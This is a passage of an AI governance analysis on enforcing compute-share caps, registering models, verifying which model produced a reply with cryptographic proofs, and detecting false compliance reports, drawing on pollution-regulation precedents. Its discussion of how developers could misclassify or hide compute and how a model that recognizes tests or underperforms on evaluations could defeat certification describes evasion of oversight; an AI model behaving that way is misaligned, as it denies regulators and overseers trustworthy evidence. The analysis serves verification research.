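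A 15% cap would allow 5.04 million GPU-hours of capabilities work, equivalent to 15,000 chips running continuously. Even the allocation with pacing exceeds that by about 1.7 million GPU-hours. A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 69 million GPU-hours under the earlier assumptions. At the cap, it would take more than six months, with no other capabilities work in that time. With 66% of its compute, the developer could finish the same run in about six weeks.

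A developer under such a cap would have a strong motive to misclassify work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* finds signs that at least one developer already sells less inference than its customers would buy, to keep chips for research. If so, that developer values an extra hour of research more than the revenue from an extra hour of service, and a cap would force it to give up some of that research.

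Larsen and Dean accept that their basic method is not robust enough for the pressure a real slowdown would create. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6% even under that pressure, a figure unrelated to Anthropic's 6% for safety research. They do not say in their summary of the auditing plan what the 6% is a percentage of, although the choice of base makes a large difference.

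If the 6% error means six percentage points of total compute, about 2.0 million GPU-hours, or 40% of the allowance, could be in the wrong category, and a developer that reported 15% might really be using 21%. If it means 6% of the reported capabilities compute, the error is about 0.3 million GPU-hours and the true share is at most 15.9%. The first reading seems more natural, because the report gives every category as a share of the total and misclassified work could come from any of them. A regulator should plan for the larger error until the authors rule it out.

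With an error of six points, the regulator would have to reject any report above 9% to be sure that nobody exceeded 15%, so an honest developer would lose 40% of its allowance. Tolerating the error may be better. A developer that cuts its capabilities work from 66% to a true share of 21% has still made 45 of the intended 51 points of reduction. From such a report, the regulator can therefore tell that a developer has slowed down substantially, but not whether one that reported 14% was really at 16%.

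### Work that fits more than one category

Safety research often makes models more useful. For example, a coding agent that notices its own mistakes is easier to trust and also finishes more tasks. Lifland and colleagues expect most research to improve both safety and usefulness in this way, and think a regulator would struggle to separate the two because the developer knows far more about the work.

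Larsen and Dean's definition counts the coding experiment as capabilities research, since any positive effect on capabilities is enough. But they define non-capabilities research as work with minimal effects on capabilities, so a project with a small effect fits both definitions. Under a strict reading, safety projects that happen to improve models would also compete with ordinary capabilities research for the same 15%, and a developer short of chip time might drop the safety projects first.

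A developer might serve a customer in March, report the chip time as customer service, and decide in June to train a model on the conversation. Larsen and Dean would then count that chip time as capabilities work, but the March report would already be out. In the allocation with pacing, serving customers takes 17.1 million GPU-hours a fortnight. If the developer later trained on a tenth of those conversations, 1.7 million GPU-hours, a third of the allowance, would move into capabilities work. The developer would have to correct its old reports or count the hours in the period when it used the data.

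To avoid this problem, Lifland and colleagues proposed a ban in August. Developers would agree not to train on customer data or buy data that outside AI systems had generated. A ban is easier to check than a changing percentage, because a single training set containing customer conversations would prove a breach. But it would deprive developers of some of their most realistic data, including examples of misuse that could help them build safeguards.

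Evaluations are harder to classify from a log. Before release, a developer may test whether a model can help someone break into computer networks. It may run the same test during development to find out which of two training methods makes a model better at programming. The model, the questions and the number of tokens could all be identical, and the only difference would be how people used the results. The links between jobs would help, because if a training experiment started the test, the auditor could put both under capabilities. But a researcher could still use last month's safety results to choose a training method without starting a new job.

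Idle chips affect the size of the allowance for capabilities work. Developers need spares because chips fail, and new racks may stand unused for weeks. Suppose the developer in the example receives 20,000 chips that it cannot use yet. If idle chips count towards the total, the new ones add 6.7 million GPU-hours a fortnight, and the allowance rises by 1 million GPU-hours even though the developer has served no additional customers. The rule could exclude idle time from the total, which would reduce the allowance in the original example from 5.04 million GPU-hours to 4.69 million. The developer would then have a small incentive to give its spare chips pointless work, which an auditor could look for in the log.

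Larsen and Dean concede that they have no precise definition of capabilities work, but argue that the exact boundary is not very important as long as developers cannot use the permitted internal work to make large capability gains. This answer works well for many small disputes, such as whether a 200 GPU-hour test counts as capabilities work when the allowance is 5 million GPU-hours.

It is less clear whether the condition holds. In the allocation with pacing, non-capabilities research takes 11% of compute, compared with the 15% allowed for capabilities work. In their August modelling, Lifland and colleagues assumed that spending 25% of compute on safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending an extra 5% on them directly. If the same one-fifth ratio applied here, the non-capabilities research would advance capabilities as much as another 2.2 percentage points of compute,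 or about 0.74 million GPU-hours. That would add about 15% to the developer's capabilities allowance, even if it had classified every job correctly. The gain could also be much larger than the chip time suggests, since one small safety experiment might reveal a better way to train every later model.

The random sample of non-capabilities projects offers some protection against misclassification. Larsen and Dean suggest sampling 30 projects, with the chance of selection proportional to compute. If a fifth of the compute in this category actually went to capabilities research, the chance that all 30 selections would miss it would be 0.8^30, or about 0.1%. If only 2% did, the chance would be 0.98^30, or about 55%. The sample is therefore well suited to finding the large abuses that Larsen and Dean care about most, as long as readers can recognize capabilities research from a description that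 the developer helped to write.

In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed a different solution: requiring developers to publish the results and most of the code from their safety research. A developer would then have little reason to secretly use its safety compute for capabilities research, because it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The regulator would only have to check that the developer had published the work. However, developers might keep their best models and code out of safety research to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant. Lifland and colleagues would therefore begin with a safety minimum of about 5% of compute, low enough that it would do little harm if developers spent it all on capabilities. Alternatively, they would have auditors estimate how much a developer could gain by using the findings in its leading models.

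That estimate would require the auditor to understand the science as well as the accounts. A classification rule can limit the chip time spent on declared capabilities work, but someone also has to measure whether the models are improving faster than that work can explain.

### How much delay a cap might buy

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. That estimate depends on developers obeying the cap and on the cap covering every company that could get there first. The delay would be shorter if a developer's true share were 21%, or if an exempt rival were close behind.

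Any such estimate needs a model of how research slows when researchers have less compute. In August, Lifland and colleagues used the AI Futures Project's own model to estimate the effect of a stricter limit, which allots 70% of compute to customers, 25% to published safety research and 5% to capabilities. They assumed that the limit would begin once AI had fully automated software engineering, and took their other assumptions from two of the group's forecasters. No leading developer is known to have cut its research compute by three-quarters, so the relationship between compute and research speed that these models depend on has not been tested directly.

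One reason to expect a modest delay is that capability grows slowly with compute. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability needs a multiple of the compute for the previous one, so American developers could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than people might expect. ChinaTalk offers this as reassurance about competition with China, but it also implies that a cap would delay capabilities less than its size suggests. Cutting the share of compute spent on capabilities work from 66% to 15% divides it by 4.4, which is only a little more than two halvings.

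Better algorithms weaken the cap further, as they would a fixed training ceiling. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, warn that laws that use compute to decide which models to regulate may respond poorly as developers rely more on efficient algorithms. The same objection applies to caps. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. More developers can afford to reach a given level of performance, and developers that already have a lot of compute can reach a higher one. A capped developer would benefit in the second way, getting more and more from the same fortnightly allowance of 5.04 million GPU-hours.

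A developer whose research compute is cut by a factor of 4.4 needs algorithms 4.4 times as efficient to do the same work, or 2.14 doublings of efficiency. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a rate of one doubling every nine months, so this would take about 19 months. If efficiency kept improving at the same rate with or without the cap, the capped developer would stay about 19 months behind where it would otherwise have been.

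| Time for efficiency to double | Delay from a cut of 4.4 times |
|---|---|
| 9 months | 19 months |
| 6 months | 13 months |
| 3 months | 6 months |

The nine-month figure may be out of date, because AI systems now do part of the research. The shorter times are hypothetical, but they show that a cap causes less delay as algorithms improve faster. Algorithms would improve very fast during an intelligence explosion, so a fixed share would lose much of its effect when people most wanted the delay.

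Adding chips has a similar effect, because the cap is a percentage. A developer that installed 4.4 times as many chips could do as much capabilities research under a 15% cap as it did before with 66% of its compute. If its total compute doubled every year while efficiency doubled every nine months, the delay calculated above would fall from 19 months to 11. This is close to Larsen and Dean's figure of one year, but the match may be a coincidence, since the calculation ignores nearly everything except compute.

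The most important omission in the efficiency objection is that researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which the cap limits along with large training runs. If experiments are the main constraint, the cap would slow the improvements that are supposed to defeat it, and the delay would grow over time instead of staying fixed. If new ideas are the main constraint, progress would continue almost as before. The objection is therefore much stronger against a limit on training runs alone than against a cap on all capabilities work.

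In his case for VCAD, Lifland argues that if a rule delays only training runs, researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime, and a "software overhang" of unused improvements builds up. Capabilities could then jump suddenly once the regulator allows a new run. Anthropic's postponement of its next flagship model is a small example. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for some of the delay, UA.News reports. A VCAD cap would count that research too.

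Limiting total research compute would remove the advantage of buying more chips. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a hard cap on each developer's research compute, a progressive tax below the cap and a separate limit on single training runs in case of evasion. A developer could not raise the cap by counting idle chips or winning more customers. Developers would still need to classify their work honestly, and the regulator would have to lower the cap as algorithms improved. The essay recommends limits that authorities can adjust as evidence comes in.

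Any constant share would also be poorly timed. Lifland and colleagues expect it to cause most of its delay while models are still relatively weak, but delay is more valuable later, when the risks are greater and AI systems could help more with safety research. One response is to make the limit depend on events. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* considers shares that change when models reach an observable level of capability. The Institute for Progress (IFP) would wait until automated AI research crossed a threshold for severe risk, then encourage developers to move resources elsewhere, such as to serving customers and building applications. Under either version, a developer's obligations would depend on a capability test as well as an account of its chip time.

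The delay might also shrink after the cap ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities for a developer that temporarily stops scaling up its training runs. It could resume at its old rate and remain behind, or it could catch up to where it would have been. The author thinks the outcome would fall somewhere between the two. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a related danger in an earlier AI Futures Project plan, in which the United States and China would pause software progress while building up large amounts of compute. If the deal collapsed, that compute would make the intelligence explosion much faster.

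A compute-share cap creates a smaller version of the same risk, since the developer keeps all its chips. In the worked example, the cap moves 17.1 million GPU-hours a fortnight out of capabilities work, mostly into serving customers. When the cap ends, the developer can return those chips to capabilities work as fast as its customer contracts allow.

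## Limits on running and releasing a model

A compute cap restricts how much work a developer's chips may do for a given purpose, while a deployment limit restricts which model may do the work. Records of deployment are usable only if an inspector can tell one model from another. Models are harder to register than aircraft because a developer can change a model overnight, copy it perfectly and run it in many data centres at once.

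### What counts as one model

An entry in a register of models could refer to a set of weights, a named version, a service or a running copy. Weights are the billions of numbers a model learns in training, stored as a file. A version is whatever the developer gives a name and number. A service is what customers reach through a website or their own software. A running copy is a set of weights loaded onto chips and answering requests. The table shows when each kind of register would need a new entry.

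| What an entry covers | Updated model | Fine-tuned model | Smaller model trained on its outputs | Agent that starts copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of weights | If any weight changes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Named version | If the developer renames it | If someone names it | If someone names it | No |
| Service | No | If sold separately | If sold separately | No |
| Running copy | For every replaced copy | For every copy | For every copy | For every copy |

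A registry can identify a model most precisely by its weights. Anyone who has the weights file can compute its fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if even one weight changes, and compare it with the registered one. But a trivial correction changes the fingerprint as completely as months of new training, so each entry would also have to name the model that the new weights came from.

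A register of weights would miss updates that don't change the weights. A developer can improve a service by rewriting its hidden instructions, connecting it to more tools or letting it reason for longer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can make many attempts or reason at length. These illustrative numbers would put the second model well below both the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and the revoked American threshold, even though it could do the same thing.

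A broader fingerprint of each model would help. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a way to prove which model an online service used, in which the provider commits to the weights, the number formats, the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing each token. A register built on this would record changes to the instructions as well as the weights, but it would also fill up with minor entries because developers edit instructions often.

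Services and version names are easier for the public to understand, but the provider controls what runs under them. It can save money by sending some requests to a smaller model or by storing the weights at lower precision. According to Song, statistical tests that compare a service's answers with reference samples fail if the provider uses another model for 20% of replies or fewer.

Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialized dataset) makes it unclear when a waiting period should start. Suppose a rule bans internal use of a model for 90 days after it is finished, and a developer finishes one on January 1, 2027. If every new set of weights starts a new wait, a small repair on March 20 delays use from April 1 to June 18. If fine-tuned weights keep the original date, the developer can spend the 90 days improving the model and use a much stronger one on April 1. The lag that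 elifland and romeo define avoids both results because it also permits any model no more capable than those already old enough. The developer could use the repaired model on April 1 but not the stronger one. To enforce this lag, however, an inspector would need a capability test as well as a fingerprint.

Companies often fine-tune models they did not develop. Ansari treats developers, deployers, fine-tuners and users as separate parties, each of whom could undermine a rule in a different way. For example, a deployer might misstate which model it runs, and a fine-tuner might remove the developer's safeguards. If only the original developer has to register, nobody is responsible for registering the version that a software firm adapts for hospitals.

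A smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs may share no weights with it, so comparing the two files may reveal no connection. The evidence is in the chip log, because someone had to run the larger model to produce the training text. If the larger model was still in its waiting period, using it to train another model would normally itself be a breach. But if an outside customer collected the outputs, the developer's log would show only ordinary sales.

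An agent that starts more copies of itself creates no new weights, version or service, so only a register of running copies would include them. That register would be out of date within seconds. The number of copies is also a poor measure of how much work the agents do, since one set of weights loaded onto a group of chips can answer many requests at once. GPU-hours are a better measure. An inspector could find out who started the work by using the links between jobs that Larsen and Dean want in compute-use reports.

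No single unit of registration handles all four cases. A register should probably start with the weights and add the parent model, the completion date and the services that use the weights. The fingerprint is the only part of the entry an inspector could check from the weights file alone.

### Delaying internal use

Outsiders can see a public release because the developer announces it and customers can use the model. If a rule forbids release before June 1 and the model goes on sale in May, anyone with an account can show that the developer broke the rule. Early access for selected customers is harder to see, particularly if they have signed confidentiality agreements. A rule would also have to define how many customers can have access before it counts as a release.

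Internal deployment produces none of this evidence. The users are employees or AI agents, and the chips look the same whether they run an old model or a new one. The rule is also harder to check because it covers everything the developer runs. A single reply can prove that a developer has used a forbidden model, but proving that it hasn't requires knowing which model every internal workload ran.

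Lifland adds that auditors would have to separate internal workloads from external ones. As with a compute cap, they would also have to confirm that the developer has no unreported chips and is not doing research through publicly available models, whether its own or a rival's.

Verifying a ban on internal use requires much more precision than verifying a cap on compute shares. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and one running copy of its new model needs 64 of them. Ten copies would use 640 chips, or 0.64% of the total, which is negligible under a 15% cap on capabilities research, but all ten would breach a ban on internal use. If an audit can misclassify 6% of total compute, as Larsen and Dean's error estimate may imply, those 6,000 chips could run 93 copies.

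How much this matters depends on the purpose of the delay. If the aim is to stop a new model from speeding up AI research, ten copies do less damage than a thousand, and a regulator could tolerate small violations. If the aim is to keep an untested model away from the developer's own code and security systems, one copy is enough to defeat that aim. A rule with the second aim needs a nearly complete record rather than an estimated percentage.

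Even a complete record would include permitted uses of the new model. Developers run a model during training, to generate answers that the training program scores, and again to test it for dangerous abilities. Amodei's proposed waiting period has exceptions for safety work. An inspector would need to know which model each job used and for what purpose. This raises the same classification problems as a compute cap, on a smaller scale. Ansari notes that the European Union's AI Act covers internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions, but that nobody has worked out in detail what this requires when the systems run.

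A model's age is easier to establish than its purpose. If a developer registers a fingerprint of the model's weights on the day it finishes training, the entry proves that those weights existed by that date. If the developer can prove ninety days later that a reply came from the same weights, that also proves it waited long enough. Until recently, developers had no practical way to prove that a reply came from a particular large model without showing someone the weights.

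### Proving which model replied

FlashProve, which Anthropic released as open-source software on November 2, 2026, is a research prototype for proving which model produced an output. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help check whether developers comply with pacing rules. They could also help regulators who require companies to serve only approved models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

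The provider first publishes a commitment, which is a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights. For each request, it then generates a zkSNARK, a short proof that it carried out the computation correctly, which does not reveal the weights. A customer or inspector who has the commitment, request, reply and proof can check that they match, without needing AI chips. The check fails if the provider has swapped in different weights.

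Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. These are the company's own measurements, as given in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*:

| Step | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment | About 39 minutes, enough for roughly 16 million requests |
| Generating proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
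| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Overhead per GPU | About 72 times on average and 94 times at the heaviest load |

At 110 tokens a second, a proof for 1,024 tokens takes about 9.3 seconds. Proving a million such requests a day would keep about 108 H100s busy, and an inspector could check them all with about 250 processor threads. A large developer could easily afford this. Proving everything would be much harder to afford, because proofs take 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a standard program for running models, needs to process the same text.

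Spot checks would reduce the GPU time spent on proofs. At the average overhead, proving 1% of requests would add about 72% to the GPU time for processing all requests, and proving 0.1% would add about 7%. Song likewise relies on proving at most 1% of replies to keep proofs from costing more than the service.

Suppose a developer records every internal reply, and an inspector picks one in a thousand at random and asks for proof of which model produced it. If 1,000 of the replies came from a forbidden model, the chance of picking at least one is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. With 5,000 it is over 99%. A research team that relied on the forbidden model every day would soon exceed that number. The developer would have to finalize the record before the inspector chose the sample, because otherwise it could leave out the incriminating replies.

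For internal deployment, the most important weakness is that FlashProve can prove that an approved model produced a given reply, but not that no other model was also running. If nobody asks for proof of a reply, or knows that the reply exists, the system provides no evidence about it. Song adds that such a proof shows that the provider has a valid record of the computation, but not which chip did the work. Without a separate account of chip time, an inspector therefore could not match proofs to chips and treat the rest as suspicious.

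The prototype also proves less about ordinary replies than the title of Ticong's article, *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, suggests. It works on a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and picks tokens by a fixed rule, whereas commercial services usually use floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors, and choose among likely tokens at random. Ticong reports that researchers compared 192 replies from conventional software with the whole-number version. None matched that version's preferred token at every position, so a check requiring exact matches would have failed all 192, even for a developer that used the right model. A more tolerant rule would let honest replies pass but give less assurance about which model wrote them.

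Song tries to solve this by proving that samples of the ordinary computation are correct within set limits for rounding error. The default settings accept a reply even if just under half its tokens break the rule the provider committed to for choosing them. This is adequate against a provider that wants to save money by using a cheaper model throughout, but poorly suited to enforcing a ban on a stronger model, which might need to supply only the important parts of an answer. Lowering the tolerance from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and each proof then takes about 6.6 times as much work. The design comes from one independent researcher, and most of its full tests used models far smaller than Maverick.

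Other limits may be temporary. FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, much less than a normal working session, and works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use part of their weights for each token. Infobae reports that FlashProve hides the weights but reveals the model's architecture. *Sable* (2026), a paper on a rival system, points out that a reply that someone has cut short still passes as a shorter reply. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic warns that its paper, its formally verified protocol and its working code may not match exactly. The company describes the software as unmaintained and has announced no plan to use it for Claude, its commercial model.

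Proof of which version of a model is running would be useful on its own for public AI services. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the safety research group FAR.AI, describes such proof as technically feasible. An auditor could use it to check whether customers are using the model that evaluators tested or a modified one to which the test results no longer apply.

### Why identity is not enough

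Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their official tests but exceeded the emissions limit on the road. The company had declared that its two-litre diesels met the American limit of 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. In 2013, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, had West Virginia University researchers test three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally stayed within it. Yet both Volkswagens met the limit in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator.

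Volkswagen blamed the excess emissions on technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars in December 2014 to update their software. California tested them again and emissions were still too high. In September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not certify the next year's diesels without an explanation, the company admitted that the cars contained software designed to recognize the test. About 482,000 cars in the United States had this software. The US Environmental Protection Agency found that it used the steering, speed, running time and air pressure to detect a test, and ran the full emission controls only during one.

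A system like FlashProve would not have exposed this. The car ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, so the software's fingerprint would have matched both times. People who did not depend on Volkswagen for access to the car exposed the gap by measuring its exhaust emissions in normal use.

A register of AI models could fail in the same way. Proof of a model's identity can reveal that a developer gave evaluators one model and customers another. But if a single model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, the proof will succeed and the certificate will still be misleading. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) say it is a very difficult open problem to design evaluations that still work when someone has trained a model to underperform on them.

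Researchers can check a model's register entry by using the public service through ordinary accounts, on tasks that resemble normal work, and comparing their results with those in the register. They can do this without the developer's permission if its terms of service allow it, though they would have to repeat the tests as the service changes. Outsiders can measure how a model behaves inside a company only if the company or the law gives them access, such as through the embedded evaluators Amodei proposes.

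### Published weights

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. A register can record these releases very well because anyone can compute the file's fingerprint and check the date. A developer that released a model too early could hardly deny it.

After a developer releases a model's weights for download, the register can do little, because people can copy the file and run it on their own machines without telling anyone. Download figures do not show how many copies are running, since one person may download the file many times and another may pass a single download to a hundred colleagues. A register of running copies would therefore depend on every owner to report.

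Modified versions of a model are just as hard to track. Anthropic tested FlashProve on a version of Meta's model that a third party had compressed to four bits per weight, which gave it a different fingerprint from the original. The program could handle this version with one 80 GB AI chip and about 290 GB of ordinary memory. Anyone with similar equipment could make another version, and nobody else would know that it existed and needed registering. Ansari finds that fine-tuning can also remove safeguards built into a model, although outside controls, such as those of the platform that hosts it, may survive.

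Publishing a model's weights makes it easier to check what a known host is running. An inspector who has the weights can repeat the computation and compare the results, without needing a computationally intensive proof. Song cites one such method, DiFR, which detected four-bit versions almost perfectly. A regulator could require large cloud companies to report which open models they host and could then check a sample of replies. This would cover much commercial use but miss people who run models on their own hardware.

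A limit on the number of copies would have to take effect before publication. Petrie and colleagues propose chips in tamper-proof enclosures that would encrypt a model's weights before they left the chip, so that only chips on an approved list could decrypt and run them. They think some version is technically feasible, but several problems remain unsolved. The weights would have to stay encrypted from the start, so the scheme could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

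## How a false report is detected

Posted timetables, GPU-hour logs and model register entries all come from the party that the limit restricts. That party has a financial reason to report truthfully only if it expects to lose more by lying than it would gain, which depends on both the chance of detection and the size of the penalty.

### When a penalty deters

In the 1968 paper *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Gary Becker treated offending as a choice people make by weighing what they expect to gain and lose. Let p be the chance that the authorities detect and punish a breach, F the penalty and G the gain. If a firm cares only about its average result, the threat deters the breach when p × F > G.

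Suppose exceeding a compute cap lets a developer release a model three months early and earn an extra $200 million in profit. If the fine is $1 million, the developer still gains $199 million even if the regulator catches every breach, so better detection cannot help. If the fine is $1 billion, the regulator would have to catch and punish more than 20% of breaches to make them unprofitable on average.

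The regulator might also confiscate the gain. The developer then keeps the $200 million only if it is not caught, so the condition becomes p × F > (1 − p) × G. p would have to exceed 99.5% with the $1 million fine and about 17% with the $1 billion fine.

p is lower than the accuracy of any single test suggests, because several steps must all succeed. If an audit has a 50% chance of covering the relevant job, the auditor a 60% chance of recognizing the breach and the regulator a 50% chance of winning in court, p is only 15%. Even the billion-dollar fine would then fail to deter false reporting, with or without confiscation.

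Under a reporting duty, a developer that has broken the limit must choose between admitting it and lying. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed this choice in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). If admitting a breach costs $10 million and being caught in a lie costs $100 million, lying is cheaper on average whenever the chance of being caught is below 10%. The penalty for a false report therefore has to be several times the penalty for an admitted breach. This supports Larsen and Dean's plan to publish compute figures where false statements carry penalties.

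A company cannot pay more than it owns, so if its leaders believe that a few extra months of AI research would give them a decisive lead over every rival, no fine may be large enough to meet Becker's condition. Personal penalties for executives could still deter them, and a regulator could still stop the work if it found the breach before the developer had gained anything.

### Estimates, meters and auditors

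Pollution regulators have tried very different ways of getting true figures from companies. In 1986, two years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the toxic chemicals that industrial plants release. A covered plant with at least ten full-time employees must report if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. The plant may rely on data it already has or on a reasonable estimate, and the law does not require it to measure anything.

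Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the US Toxics Release Inventory throughout fell by nearly half. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton's *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006) compared companies' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the large drops companies reported did not always appear in the readings.

De Marchi and Hamilton also examined the digits in the reports. In many sets of real measurements, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9, a pattern called Benford's law. The reports for lead and nitric acid, two closely regulated chemicals, did not fit the pattern. The mismatch is a reason to examine those reports more closely, but it does not prove that any particular plant lied, since rough estimates and rounding also distort digits. The monitors are also an imperfect check,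 because they pick up pollution from other sources and their readings vary with the weather.

Reporting thresholds can create an apparent improvement even when every report is true. A plant that cuts its use of a chemical from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 no longer has to report, and its entire release disappears from the total. In *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), Lori Bennear estimated that this effect might account for up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts. A developer whose training runs fell just below a FLOP threshold would disappear from a register in the same way.

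The Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, capped sulphur dioxide emissions from American power stations and issued allowances, each of which let the holder emit one ton. Most large coal-burning units had to install instruments in their chimneys that measured the gas continuously, instead of relying on estimates. Operators sent hourly figures to the Environmental Protection Agency every quarter, and the agency published them.

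Operators had little to gain from a broken instrument. When readings were missing, the rules required them to substitute a value, which became less favourable to them as the gaps grew longer or more frequent. A station that emitted more than its allowances covered owed an automatic penalty of $2,000 per excess ton, in 1990 dollars, and had to give up some of the following year's allowances to cover the excess. Allowances often traded at about $150 in the 1990s. At that price, by Becker's condition, buying an allowance was cheaper than cheating if the chance of detection was above 7.5%, and with hourly measurements the real chance was far higher.

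Nearly every station complied. The programme's sources emitted 15.7 million tons in 1990 and about 5.2 million in 2010, although later regulations caused some of that fall. The programme is the best precedent for enforcement by published data, but the agency was measuring one gas at a known set of chimneys and did not have to judge why a station had burned its coal.

Continuous meters can also give false figures if the operator controls them. In *Quantifying Coal Power Plant Responses to Tighter SO2 Emissions Standards in China* (2018), Valerie Karplus, Shuang Zhang and Douglas Almond compared meter readings from Chinese power stations with satellite measurements. In the regions with the strictest new limits, the meters showed a large drop in SO2 that the satellite data did not confirm. As with Volkswagen's cars, an instrument outside the company's control revealed the discrepancy.

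The Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting plants to have a private firm audit their emissions, but the auditors were the weak point because each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year test of an alternative on 473 plants by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. About half of the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other technicians to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, these auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

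Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit on particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. Repeat measurements indicated that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which allowed the plants to pass. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate amount. Because the trial changed several things at once, its results don't separate the effects of the random assignment, the central fund and the repeat measurements.

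More inspections alone achieved less in a related trial with the same regulator, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). The four researchers increased visits to some plants, but compliance improved only slightly. They thought this was because the extra visits went to plants at random, whereas the regulator normally focused on the plants it suspected of the worst pollution.

### What this means for a compute-use report

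Existing AI rules most resemble the Toxics Release Inventory. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own compute figures. None had an independent technical way to check that the figures were accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant run. The United Nations brief on verification also warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks.

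The quickest improvement would be to compare a developer's figures with records kept by someone else. If the developer rents chips, its cloud provider already logs the type of chip and the hours used for billing. Ansari rates such records as usable now. Tax collection shows how much a second set of records can matter. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that people misreport about 1% of wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, and about 55% of income that nobody else reports. However, each cloud provider's records cover only the work a developer does on that provider's chips, and a developer that uses its own data centres has no such records to check against.

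The evidence from Gujarat is directly relevant to who should audit a developer. If developers chose and paid the firms that checked their compute-use reports, an auditor that found too many errors could expect to lose the contract. A regulator could instead collect a fee from every developer to pay for audits, assign auditors at random and have a second auditor reclassify some of the same jobs. The second auditor would be especially useful for a share cap, because deciding whether an experiment counts as capabilities research requires judgment. Larsen and Dean hope for an audit error of 6%, but even that depends on the auditor wanting to find mistakes.

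A regulator could adapt a rule from the Acid Rain Program and count every unexplained GPU-hour in the log as capabilities research. The developer in the earlier example has 33.6 million GPU-hours a fortnight. If 1% of them were missing from its log, those 336,000 hours would use up almost 7% of its 5.04 million-hour allowance. The developer would then have a strong reason to keep complete records, but also an incentive to fill the gaps with false entries. The regulator would therefore need a way to test whether the entries were real.

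### Making the totals add up

Compute accounting is one way to detect a false report. The declared workloads and idle time must account for the full capacity of the declared chips over a given period. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, describes the method. Its main audience is governments that want to check each other's use of thousands of chips over several months, but a domestic regulator could use the same arithmetic.

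Suppose the developer above reports jobs and idle time totaling 31 million GPU-hours. The developer must then explain the missing 2.6 million hours, which are either a logging error or omitted work. This check requires only a reliable chip count and the elapsed time.

A developer is harder to catch if it makes its reported total correct by overstating how long a legitimate job took. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes 6.9 million GPU-hours if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A report of 9 million GPU-hours implies a rate of only 3.1 × 10^14. The difference of about 2.1 million GPU-hours, more than 40% of the fortnight's capabilities allowance, could be due to honest inefficiency or a hidden job.

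Baker and colleagues list several signs of hidden work. The declared jobs would look unnecessarily slow, the chips would use more electricity than those jobs needed, or the detailed pattern of power use would not match the jobs. To judge whether a job was too slow, an inspector has to decide how fast an efficient developer could have done it. If the inspector expects chips to reach 50% of their rated peak and an honest developer reaches only 40%, a fifth of its computing time will look unexplained. The paper suggests that inspectors could help the developer reach the expected speed, possibly with compensation for the money this saves. The developer could then no longer blame inefficiency, but inspectors would learn in detail how it trains its models.

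Inspectors could also rerun random segments of a declared training run on chips they trust and check whether they get approximately the same result. A developer filing a false entry would then have to supply code, data and intermediate results that reproduce it. Baker and colleagues note that a determined developer might still fabricate a result that passes, and they list better tests for such fabrication among the unsolved research problems.

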